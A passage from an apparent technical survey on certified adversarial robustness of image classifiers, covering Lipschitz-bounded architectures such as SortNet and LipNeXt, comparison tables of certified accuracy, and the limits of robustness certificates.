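Distance neurons are hard to train because the gradient reaches only the input with the largest difference, so Zhang and colleagues used smoothed gradients during training. With a small ordinary network on top, their distance-neuron network certified 35.4% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, compared with 33.4% for the best earlier method. SortNet, introduced in the 2022 work, generalises the distance neuron by sorting the absolute values of its shifted inputs and taking a weighted sum of the sorted list. Putting all the weight on the first entry recovers the distance neuron.

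At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, SortNet reached a certified accuracy of about 40%, compared with 35.8% for the best ReLU network from certified training. At 2/255, ReLU networks did better, with 65% to SortNet's roughly 57%. A built-in ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant therefore helps mainly at the larger radius, where interval training must suppress many useful weights.

### Attention and transformers

Transformers, the architecture of language models and many recent vision models, treat their input as a list of vectors called tokens. In a vision model, each token represents a patch of the image. The central operation of a transformer, attention, applies a linear map to the tokens and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To compute the weights, it takes dot products between tokens, exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1.

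This operation has no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose three tokens have the values 0, 10 and −10, and all the weight matrices are set to 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with all three, so its output is their plain average, 0. If its value changes to 0.01, its dot products with the other two become 0.1 and −0.1. The average then gives more weight to 10 than to −10, and the output rises to 0.67, a change 67 times as large as the change in the input. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the factor for very small changes is about 6,700, and it grows with the square of the token values.

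Hyunjik Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that attention becomes Lipschitz if the negative squared distance between tokens replaces the dot product, but their bound gets worse as the number of tokens grows. CertViT, a 2023 method by Gupta and Verma that used this kind of attention, certified 33.1% of CIFAR-10 images at ℓ2 radius 36/255 and only 2.3% of TinyImageNet images.

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) keeps the overall layout of a vision transformer but replaces attention with shifts, which move some channels to neighbouring positions. It reports certified accuracies of 65.2% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on TinyImageNet, but these certificates may not be sound. Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and at test time *LipShiFT* multiplies the Lipschitz bound by the share of neurons that dropout keeps. In the usual implementation, dropout is inactive at test time,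 so this lowers the bound without making the network less sensitive.

In language models, the product bound is far from usable at scale. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training. A small transformer with a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of held-out tokens in Shakespeare's text. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

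Dividing by a bound of 10²⁶⁴ makes any certified radius too small to be useful, but the bound is a poor measure of the network's real sensitivity. On one batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues see the main benefit in training, which stayed stable without the usual normalisation layers.

A more promising design gives attention the same form as CPL. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract a small multiple η of the attention average from each token. If the matrix A in the dot products also maps the tokens being averaged, this update is a gradient step on a convex function. The step is 1-Lipschitz in the token being updated as long as η is at most 2/‖Ay‖² for every possible token y. In the example above, keeping η at or below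 0.02 removes the factor of 67.

Furuya and colleagues also prove that such networks can approximate any function with matching Lipschitz bounds, for any number of tokens. But the Lipschitz constant of 1 applies only to changes in one token while the others stay fixed. The constant for changes in the other tokens is finite but may be much larger, and an attacker who alters an image can change all its tokens at once. Brau and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

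### LipNeXt

LipNeXt (ICLR 2026) has the scale and layout of a transformer but uses no attention or convolutions. Its weights are square orthogonal matrices, and the optimiser keeps them orthogonal.

The exact update multiplies a weight matrix by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and this exponential is slow to compute. But large networks train with small steps, so a few terms of its power series are enough. When the entries of Δ are smallest, LipNeXt uses I + Δ + Δ²/2. It adds one or two more terms for larger updates and computes the full exponential only for the largest. This adds at most five matrix products to an ordinary update.

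The short series does not produce an exactly orthogonal matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix at the edge of the range where LipNeXt uses the series, each update lengthens every vector by about 2 parts in 10 million, which could add up to 0.2% over 10,000 updates. LipNeXt therefore replaces every weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass over the data. Without this step, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

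LipNeXt combines information from different parts of the image by shifting a sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions. Pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, so a shift only rearranges numbers and preserves length exactly. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its transpose undoes the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of features.

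Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on a single channel preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. They state the theorem in general, but it can fail when the kernel is not small compared with the image. On a row of four pixels with wraparound, for example, the kernel (½, −½, −½, −½) also preserves length. Kernels used in practice are small, so the theorem still supports using shifts. Certified accuracy at 36/255 was 53.6% without any shifts. It was 67.4% when all the channels were shifted, perhaps limited by the loss of information about where features were.

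The activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of only half the channels, it would equal MinMax up to a rotation. The last step before classification computes the Euclidean norm of each channel over all positions and is also 1-Lipschitz.

### Certified accuracies compared

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 without extra training data. LiResNet, the residual architecture used in the earlier tests of the EMMA loss, limits its Lipschitz constant through the training loss, using the power method. BRONet is built from BRO layers.

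| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
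| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

These rows differ in architecture, loss and tuning as well as in the type of layer. AOL's lead at 108/255, for instance, comes with low clean accuracy and probably reflects a loss that favours large radii. A fairer comparison uses networks of similar size, all trained on the same extra images from a diffusion model.

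| Layer type, with generated data | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Cayley | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 54.3% |
| SLL | 83 million | 85.6% | 76.8% | 66.0% | 53.3% |
| SOC | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| Norm limit in the loss | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
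| BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The first six rows differ by about 2 points at most at every radius. Cayley layers, which looked outdated in the first table, gain 16 points at 36/255 and nearly match BRO. The choice of formula therefore matters much less for accuracy than the rest of the network and its training data, but it still affects speed and memory.

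LipNeXt has the highest figures in the second table, but it also has at least three times as many parameters as any other network there. At equal size and without generated data, it led BRONet by 0.6 points at 36/255 and 3.4 points at 108/255. Its main advantage is that it scales more easily to larger sizes. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which mainstream software handles inefficiently at low precision, and LiResNet sometimes overflows at low precision. LipNeXt avoids both problems. Its billion-parameter version takes 8.9 minutes per pass over ImageNet on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million parameters.

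On ImageNet, the networks for the two radii are trained separately.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean and certified, 36/255 | Clean and certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
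| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

With generated data, the much smaller BRONet came within half a point of the largest LipNeXt at radius 36/255. The improvement at radius 1 is larger, but LiResNet is the only earlier network in that comparison.

In scaling tests at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes, increasing width improved certified accuracy more reliably than increasing depth. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with a gain at each increase in width. At a width of 2,048, going from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, but 128 layers gave 26.8%. When the network was limited to a billion parameters, 32 layers worked best.

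Randomised smoothing still achieves far higher certified accuracy at this radius. On ImageNet, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at radius 1 in 2019. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached about 54% in 2022 by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before passing the image to a large pretrained classifier. Unlike LipNeXt's guarantees, these are only probabilistic.

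## Why certified accuracy is lower than empirical accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the most robust network known keeps 73.7% accuracy under attack, while the best deterministic certificates cover 41.8% of the test images. These figures come from two different networks, trained in different ways on very different amounts of data, so the 32-point gap between them does not measure how loose today's proofs are. For certified ReLU networks at this radius, looseness accounts for little more than one point.

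### The two records

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports record accuracy under attack, achieved by scaling up adversarial training. The team first trained networks of many sizes on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted formulas for how the loss falls with network size and amount of data. According to these formulas, an earlier record-setting network with 267 million parameters was too large for the compute used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters beat it with the same compute.

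Their best network trained on 300 million different generated images, with one real image mixed in for every seven generated ones. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network classifies 93.7% of clean test images correctly and 73.7% under AutoAttack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, still ranked it first in April 2026.

SortNet, the 1-Lipschitz architecture for the ℓ∞ norm, holds the record for certified accuracy. It originally certified 40.4% of test images, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised this to 41.8% by adding generated training images. The certified record has risen by only 10 points since 2018, when interval training certified 32.0%, while the record under attack has risen by 28 points since 2017, when Mądry's network had 45.8% accuracy.

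### Splitting the gap

Let A be the accuracy under attack of the best attacked network, B the accuracy under attack of a certified network, and C the certified accuracy of that second network. Then

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The first bracket is the empirical accuracy lost by making a network certifiable. The second is the remaining slack in the certificate, meaning the share of images that withstand every attack tried but have no proof of robustness.

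The first bracket measures the accuracy lost to make a network certifiable only if the two networks are otherwise alike. De Palma's teachers and students nearly meet this condition, because the networks in each pair share the same seven-layer convolutional design and train on the same dataset, though the teacher uses adversarial training and the student uses certified training. In the table, ImageNet64 is ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, and the last two columns give the two brackets in percentage points.

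| Setting | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Accuracy lost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 73.3% | 70.7% | 64.6% | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.6% | 36.8% | 35.5% | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 34.2% | 32.3% | 27.9% | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 14.0% | 7.5 | 3.9 |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, about 70% of the gap is slack, so better verifiers could still close much of it. At 8/255, nearly 80% of the gap is lost accuracy, and even a perfect verifier would raise certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

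Training can reduce slack but also lower the network's accuracy. The teacher at 8/255 has no certified images among the 500 that De Palma tested, so all of its 41.6% accuracy under attack is slack. Certified training reduced the slack to 1.3 points, but it also lowered accuracy under attack by 4.8 points and clean accuracy from 78.2% to 55.1%. The true losses may be somewhat larger, because De Palma chose each teacher for the student it produced, not for its own robustness.

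At 8/255, the student is 38.2 points below the record. The gap between the record holder and the teacher accounts for 32.1 of those points. The teacher is also adversarially trained, but it is much smaller and was trained without generated images. This breakdown doesn't show whether a certified network could have gained those 32.1 points with the record holder's size and training data.

SortNet has a clean accuracy of 54.8% and a certified accuracy of 40.4%, so we know without running an attack that its accuracy under attack must lie between the two.

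| Certified network, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Gap to the record | Accuracy lost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network (De Palma's student) | 38.2 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| SortNet, without generated data | 33.3 | 18.9 to 33.3 | 0 to 14.5 |

Lost clean accuracy therefore accounts for more than half of SortNet's gap, regardless of how well an attack does. SortNet certifies 40.4% of images, almost as many as the 41.6% that De Palma's teacher classifies correctly under attack, though SortNet's clean accuracy is far lower.

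The earlier figures for GloRo at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 show a slack of 10.8 points, and the product bound causes about half of it.

### How much attacks miss

If attacks miss many adversarial examples, empirical accuracy is too high, and the missed examples account for part of its gap with certified accuracy. A certified network's true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, so the gap limits how much an attack can overstate robustness. For De Palma's student network at 8/255, AutoAttack can overstate it by at most 1.3 points. Salman and colleagues found, using an exact solver, that PGD overstated the robustness of a certified MNIST network by one point.

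These networks may be unusually easy to attack well, so the check may not carry over to adversarially trained networks. The evidence for those comes from comparing attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives a new attack, BETA, by treating attack and training as two linked optimisations with separate objectives. On the top RobustBench models, 30 steps of BETA gave almost the same accuracies as AutoAttack, which runs for many more iterations and uses five restarts.

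Larger corrections occur when a defence interferes with gradients. *MeanSparse* (2024) adds an operation before every activation function of an adversarially trained network. The operation replaces any feature close to its training-set average with that average, which removes small variations an attacker might use. It also makes the network flat there, so a gradient attack gets no signal. Added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.3%. An attack that ignored the flat regions when computing gradients, as Athalye and colleagues had done in 2018, reduced accuracy to 73.1%, below that of the original network.

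RobustBench also lists a drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 44.8% to 42.3%, for a network with this operation. For the leading network without it, the strongest later attack lowered accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

Missed attacks could explain the whole gap only if the record network had undiscovered adversarial examples for 32% of all test images. The largest correction here is 2.5 points. Nobody can rule out a larger one, because all these attacks follow gradients and might fail together, and complete verifiers can settle almost none of the images for such networks. But plain adversarial training has no obvious flaw like MeanSparse's and has withstood nine years of attacks, so missed attacks probably account for a few points of the gap at most.

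### What people see in attacked images

Some failures under attack may not be mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their best network. On average, people gave the original label for 64% of them. Assuming people would also recognise the 7,371 images the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.5%. The language model GPT-4, given the same task, would reach 85.3%.

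The same people scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered images, so the drop was due to the attack and not to poor image quality. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four participants, one of which was GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This rule made 727 images invalid. In 39% of these, the attacked image looked like an object of another class, and most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human average to 96.5%.

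All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The perturbations were also optimised against the network. Perturbations optimised against a person might cause more errors, so 90% is a generous estimate of human robustness.

Their formulas for the loss suggest that accuracy under attack would level off at a similar ceiling, near 90%, even with perfect generated data and unlimited computation. Matching the human average would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern GPUs.

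The ceiling also applies to certified accuracy. A network is certified on an image of a horse at 8/255 only if it classifies every image in the ball as a horse, including any that people would call a cat. This makes 100% an unreasonable target, but it explains little of the gap between 42% certified and 74% empirical accuracy, since both are well below 90%.

### Loose bounds and over-regularised networks

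The usual explanation for ReLU networks is that training on loose interval bounds shrinks harmless weights, which lowers accuracy, as the variant of the running example with weight w illustrated.

De Palma's settings fit this account. At a radius of 2/255, the interval bound had a weight of 0.01 in the training loss, and clean accuracy was 6.7 points lower than the teacher's. At 8/255, the weight was 0.5 and clean accuracy was 23 points lower. This comparison alone proves little because the radius changed along with the weight, but Melis and colleagues held the radius fixed and also found that clean accuracy rose as the weight on interval bounds fell.

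Poor tuning explains little of the gap between certified and empirical accuracy at this radius. Certified accuracies were still about 35% after the automated search by Kaulen and colleagues.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that a network can be both accurate and certifiable with interval bounds. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function such that interval arithmetic on the network gives the function's true range over every box in the region to within δ at each end.

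The running example shows how this is possible. Interval arithmetic proves a margin of only −1.5 for the original network, but one extra ReLU changes that:

m(x) = 0.5 + ReLU(2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂))

On the box, the two inner ReLUs never add up to more than 2, so the outer ReLU doesn't change the network's margin. Interval arithmetic still gives an upper bound of 4 for their sum, which puts the input of the outer ReLU between −2 and 2. The outer ReLU's output is then between 0 and 2, and the proved margin is 0.5, the exact worst case.

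However, we had to know the worst case already to write down the constant 2. The new network also has a margin of at least 0.5 everywhere outside the box, including where the original network correctly changes its prediction.

The general proof uses the same kind of clipping. It cuts the function into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a small network for each one. ReLUs clip each network's output to the height of its slice, so the error from interval arithmetic is at most δ/2 per slice. For any box, only two slices near the bottom of the true range and two near the top can contribute an error.

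Each slice is a sum of bumps on a grid. The grid must be fine enough that the function changes little between neighbouring points. On CIFAR-10, a grid with only two points along each of the 3,072 axes would have 2³⁰⁷² points. Baader and colleagues left open how large the network must be and whether ordinary training could find it.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev later proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true statement about its robustness on those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove. This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because that theorem allows the network to be chosen to suit a given function and tolerance.

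Interval bounds and accuracy are therefore compatible in theory. Interval bounds may still lower accuracy in practice, because the networks that researchers train may be too small to contain a good interval-certifiable solution, or because gradient descent may fail to find it. A general lack of capacity does not explain the 4.8-point difference in De Palma's comparison, since the teacher reaches the higher accuracy with the same architecture, but that architecture may still lack the extra capacity that interval certification requires.

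### Lipschitz limits and capacity

A different argument applies to 1-Lipschitz networks. Limiting how fast a network's scores can change seems to rule out complicated boundaries between classes, which would explain its low accuracy.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) showed that the first step of this argument is wrong. Every ordinary network has a finite Lipschitz constant L. Dividing all its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, and so the same accuracy and true robustness. The constraint therefore limits how steeply the scores can change without restricting the shape of the decision boundary.

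A 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which it could fit only by memorising the images, reached 99.96% accuracy. Another network learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at every scale, to its fourth level of detail.

If such networks can fit anything, why are they usually less accurate? Béthune and colleagues blame the loss. With two classes, cross-entropy for a correctly classified image is

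log(1 + e^(−τ|f(x)|))

where f is the score and τ is a multiplier that most software sets to 1. (It is the inverse of the temperature t used earlier.) An ordinary network can make this loss as small as it likes by scaling up f, but a 1-Lipschitz score cannot exceed the distance to the decision boundary. For an image 0.4 away, the loss is at least 0.51 at τ = 1, not much below the 0.69 for an image exactly on the boundary. Training therefore keeps working on the margins of images that are already correct. At τ = 100 the loss for the same image is practically zero, which leaves the network free to deal with its mistakes. With a well-chosen loss setting, a network of only 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

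Clean accuracy measures how many images a network classifies correctly, not how large their certified radii are. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the certified radius, because it multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant L by the same factor. The radius depends on the margin divided by L, so a network with a huge L and an ordinary margin has a certified radius too small to be useful. The random-label experiment likewise measured only how many images the network fitted. To certify images at radius ε, the network must fit their labels and also keep every decision boundary at least ε away from them.

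The benchmark images themselves do not prevent high certified accuracy. Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues showed in 2020 that images of different classes in common datasets are further apart than the perturbations used in robustness tests. When the distance between classes exceeds 2ε, the theorem of Leino and colleagues guarantees that a function with global Lipschitz constant 1 can certify every image in the dataset.

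But the theorem gives no guarantee for new images, and the nearest-neighbour rule in its proof classifies new photographs poorly when it compares raw pixels. Another difficulty, from the human study, is that some of the certified balls would have to contain pictures that look like another class.

Capacity still matters for the networks people build. Networks of ordinary neurons with a strict ℓ∞ Lipschitz limit can certify only a very small radius, even for the OR function, which is why SortNet uses a different kind of neuron. In the ℓ2 norm, Hu and colleagues report that earlier Lipschitz-based networks often underfit even CIFAR-100, failing to learn their training images well, and that making them larger soon stopped helping much. LipNeXt kept improving up to the largest sizes tested. A network that underfits lacks capacity or is badly optimised, regardless of what 1-Lipschitz functions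 as a class can represent in theory.

Larger margins aren't always worth having, either. Béthune and colleagues proved that the 1-Lipschitz classifier with the highest average certificate, counting certificates on wrong predictions as negative, can be almost as inaccurate as guessing even when the two classes don't overlap. Certified networks lose some accuracy because they are trained for larger margins than the data allow without additional errors.

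### Data and scale

Generated images have substantially improved adversarial training. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* that such images help even when the generator is trained only on the original training set. Unrealistic images drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution could also help.

Certified training may suffer from a shortage of data. Brau and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the training data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points. If this rate applied to SortNet and stayed constant, closing the 32-point gap would take between six and seven doublings, or roughly 4 million labelled images instead of 50,000.

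Adding generated images has produced much smaller gains than that rate predicts. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* added 1 to 10 million of them to CIFAR-10. This is equivalent to doubling the training set four to eight times, which should have added at least 20 points, but SortNet gained only 1.4 points over its published result. Either generated images help much less than new photographs, or the rate doesn't hold for this network and norm.

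The same experiments hint at what limits SortNet. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without dropout, which is meant to prevent overfitting.

| SortNet at ℓ∞ 8/255 | With dropout | Without dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 39.7% | 37.4% |
| With generated images | 41.3% | 41.8% |

Without extra images, the network needs dropout, which shows that it overfits. With the extra images, dropout is slightly harmful, which suggests that overfitting is no longer the main problem. If so, more data of the same kind would help little, and the remaining 32 points must have another cause. On CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many images per class, generated data raised SortNet's certified accuracy from 9.2% to 17.3%.

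Extra data help more in the ℓ2 norm. In the previous section's tables, generated images raise the certified accuracy of BRO networks by about 8 points at radius 36/255 and by 12 at 108/255. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) attributes such gains to generated images being easier to classify on average. Real datasets contain hard images that lie close to another class, and a Lipschitz-bounded network gains little robustness from fitting them. Adding easy images makes these hard ones a smaller share of the training data, so training focuses more on the rest.

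If that is right, generated data helps partly because capacity is limited. In the same study, training on generated images alone lowered certified accuracy. By contrast, Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained an ordinary network on only generated images and reached 71.7% accuracy under attack, above the previous record.

Interval-certified networks have also been trained with far less computation. De Palma's CIFAR-10 networks each took about five hours to train on a single GPU. Even at 100 trillion operations per second, that is less than 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, at least 500 times fewer than the record network needed. No one has trained an interval-certified network at the record network's scale, and it isn't clear that doing so would help, because interval bounds tend to loosen as layers get wider. In the competition results described earlier, a wider version of one certified CIFAR-10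 network had lower certified accuracy than the original and twice as many undecided images.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Published comparisons usually change several things at once and report certified accuracy only on test images. Certified accuracy on the training images would be at least as informative. A useful experiment, for which the explanations predict different results, would fix the radius at 8/255, train each type of network at several widths and on several amounts of real data, and measure certified accuracy on both training and test images.

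| Main obstacle | Certified accuracy on training images | Effect of more real images | Effect of a wider network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose bounds | low | small | small or negative |
| Too little capacity | low | small | large |
| Too little data | high | large | small |

Each certified network would need an adversarially trained counterpart with the same width and data, as in De Palma's pairs. If the adversarially trained networks improved with scale and the certified ones did not, the cause would be certified training. A final set of runs could replace interval bounds with tighter ones, using a method such as Gaussian loss smoothing to keep the optimisation stable. If the certified networks then improved, that would suggest the interval bounds had been limiting them.

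The evidence so far differs between the families. In ReLU networks at 8/255, it favours loose bounds as the explanation for the gap, since accuracy falls as the bounds get more weight in the training loss, and a better verifier could raise certified accuracy very little. At 2/255, the verifier still accounts for a major part of the gap. The effect of large-scale data on these networks is largely untested.

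For 1-Lipschitz networks in the ℓ2 norm, more data and larger networks have both brought clear gains. SortNet is the hardest case to judge, because its neurons avoid the known ℓ∞ limitation and generated data seem to have eliminated its overfitting, yet it remains 32 points below the best accuracy achieved under attack. The first step would be to measure its certified and clean accuracy on the training images.

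## What a certificate leaves unprotected

A certificate covers one prediction, one perturbation ball and an idealised network that computes in exact arithmetic. Higher certified accuracy would not extend the certificate to changes outside the ball or protect it from errors in the program that computes it.

### Stable but wrong

A classifier that labels every image "horse" is the easiest to certify. No change to an image can alter its prediction, so its certified radius is infinite at every input. On CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test images show horses, its clean and certified accuracy are both 10%.

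Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a random version of this classifier, which returns the same class with probability 0.75 for any image. If the runner-up has the remaining 0.25, the formula for randomised smoothing gives every image a valid certificate of radius 0.67σ, which therefore carries no information about the image.

Certified accuracy reveals such a classifier because it is measured on labelled test images. In deployment there are no labels, so the operator sees a prediction and a radius but can't tell from them whether the prediction is right. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, and that no current method comes close to doing this.

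The same problem arises in the running example when someone has altered the input. Suppose the network correctly classifies the original input, (1, 0), and an attacker moves it right, across the decision boundary at x₁ = 1.25.

| Input | Margin of the true class | Prediction | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the original | 0.5 | right | 0.25 |
| (2, 0), moved by 1 | −1.5 | wrong | 0.75 |
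| (3, 0), moved by 2 | −3.5 | wrong | 1.75 |

All three radii are exact, and both altered inputs have larger ones than the original.

### The argument that certificates are not yet security

Cullen and colleagues base their argument on this distinction. The certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and for an altered image that different prediction may be the correct one. Papers often describe the radius as a bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is accurate only if the input is unaltered and the original prediction is right.

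Adversarial examples can have certificates too, so a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with the input. Altered inputs may tend to have smaller certified radii, because attacks usually stop soon after crossing a boundary, but no theorem guarantees this. Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. Anyone who sees the certified radius knows that no adversarial examples lie within it and can search outside it. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

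Their last premise is that the word "guarantee" suggests complete protection, although each certificate covers only one kind of perturbation. An operator who thinks the protection is complete may drop other safeguards, in which case, they argue, the certificate provides "security theater".

The mathematical premises are correct. Hiding the radii hinders only attackers who lack the weights, because an attacker who has the weights of a Lipschitz-bounded network can compute every radius. Knowing a radius can make existing adversarial examples quicker to find, but it doesn't create new ones. The premise about operators is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues give no evidence from real deployments.

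### What a certificate does rule out

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends a use of certificates that works even when the input may already have been altered. As in Wong and Kolter's screening, the system accepts an input only if its certified radius is at least ε. If an attacker moved an accepted input by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified ball, so the model gives both the same prediction.

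In the table, a system with ε = 1 rejects (2, 0), the input that the attacker moved by 1. It wrongly accepts (3, 0), but the attacker had to move the input by 2 to get there. The method's drawback is that the system also rejects the unaltered original.

A certificate can show that no attack within the budget affected the prediction, but not that the input is untouched. Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker known to stay within the budget. The remaining disagreement is about whether any real attacker stays within it.

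Mangal and colleagues also extend the ordering of certified accuracy and accuracy under attack from a test set to the whole input distribution. They assume that different classes are at least 2ε apart and that the true label never changes within ε of an image. The human study of attacked CIFAR-10 images suggests that the second assumption fails for some of these images at 8/255.

Mangal and colleagues defend the ℓp ball as a minimum requirement, not a full description of what attackers can do. Nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that a verifier could use. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues concede that certified defences have been little used in practice.

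### Certified detection

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, build a detector of attacks on a similar rule, starting from an inequality for the margin of an altered input. To change the prediction, an attack must first remove the original margin and then build up a margin for the new class. On a network with ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, an attack of size ε can change the margin by at most √2 Lε in total, so

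new margin ≤ √2 Lε − original margin

Rejecting every input with a margin of at most √2 Lε therefore catches every successful attack within radius ε, but it can also reject many harmless inputs. On a SortNet trained on CIFAR-10, the reported share of unaltered images rejected was 10.5% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0.

These shares may be too low. The rule amounts to rejecting every input whose certified radius is at most ε, yet Zhang and colleagues report 22.0% for a baseline that does the same on the same kind of network at radius 0.1. The constant in the threshold could explain the difference. SortNet limits the change in each score separately, so two scores can each move by ε in opposite directions, and the safe threshold is 2ε. A threshold of √2 ε rejects fewer images, but the proof doesn't cover it.

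Ordinary networks have no useful global bound, so the detectors estimate a local constant for them by attacking each incoming image. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every successful attack tested within the budget, but also about 30% of unaltered images at radius 0.1. For 62% to 82% of the attacks, the estimate was high enough for the proof to apply. But checking this requires the original image, which a deployed detector doesn't have, so its operator can't tell when the guarantee holds.

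### Changes outside the ball

Many changes that don't change an image's meaning are very large when measured pixel by pixel. The table gives three examples for a 32 × 32 colour image. For comparison, the largest standard radii are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.42 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Change | Largest change to one value | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a vertical edge between black and white by one pixel | 255/255 | 9.8 |
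| Putting a black 5 × 5 sticker on a white background | 255/255 | 8.7 |
| Brightening every value by 16/255 | 16/255 | 3.5 |

Small rotations have the same effect as the moving edge, and colour shifts act like the brightening. Stickers matter most in practice, because an attacker can put one on an object without access to the camera's data. Mangal and colleagues cite printed eyeglass frames that fooled face recognition and patches that caused a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign.

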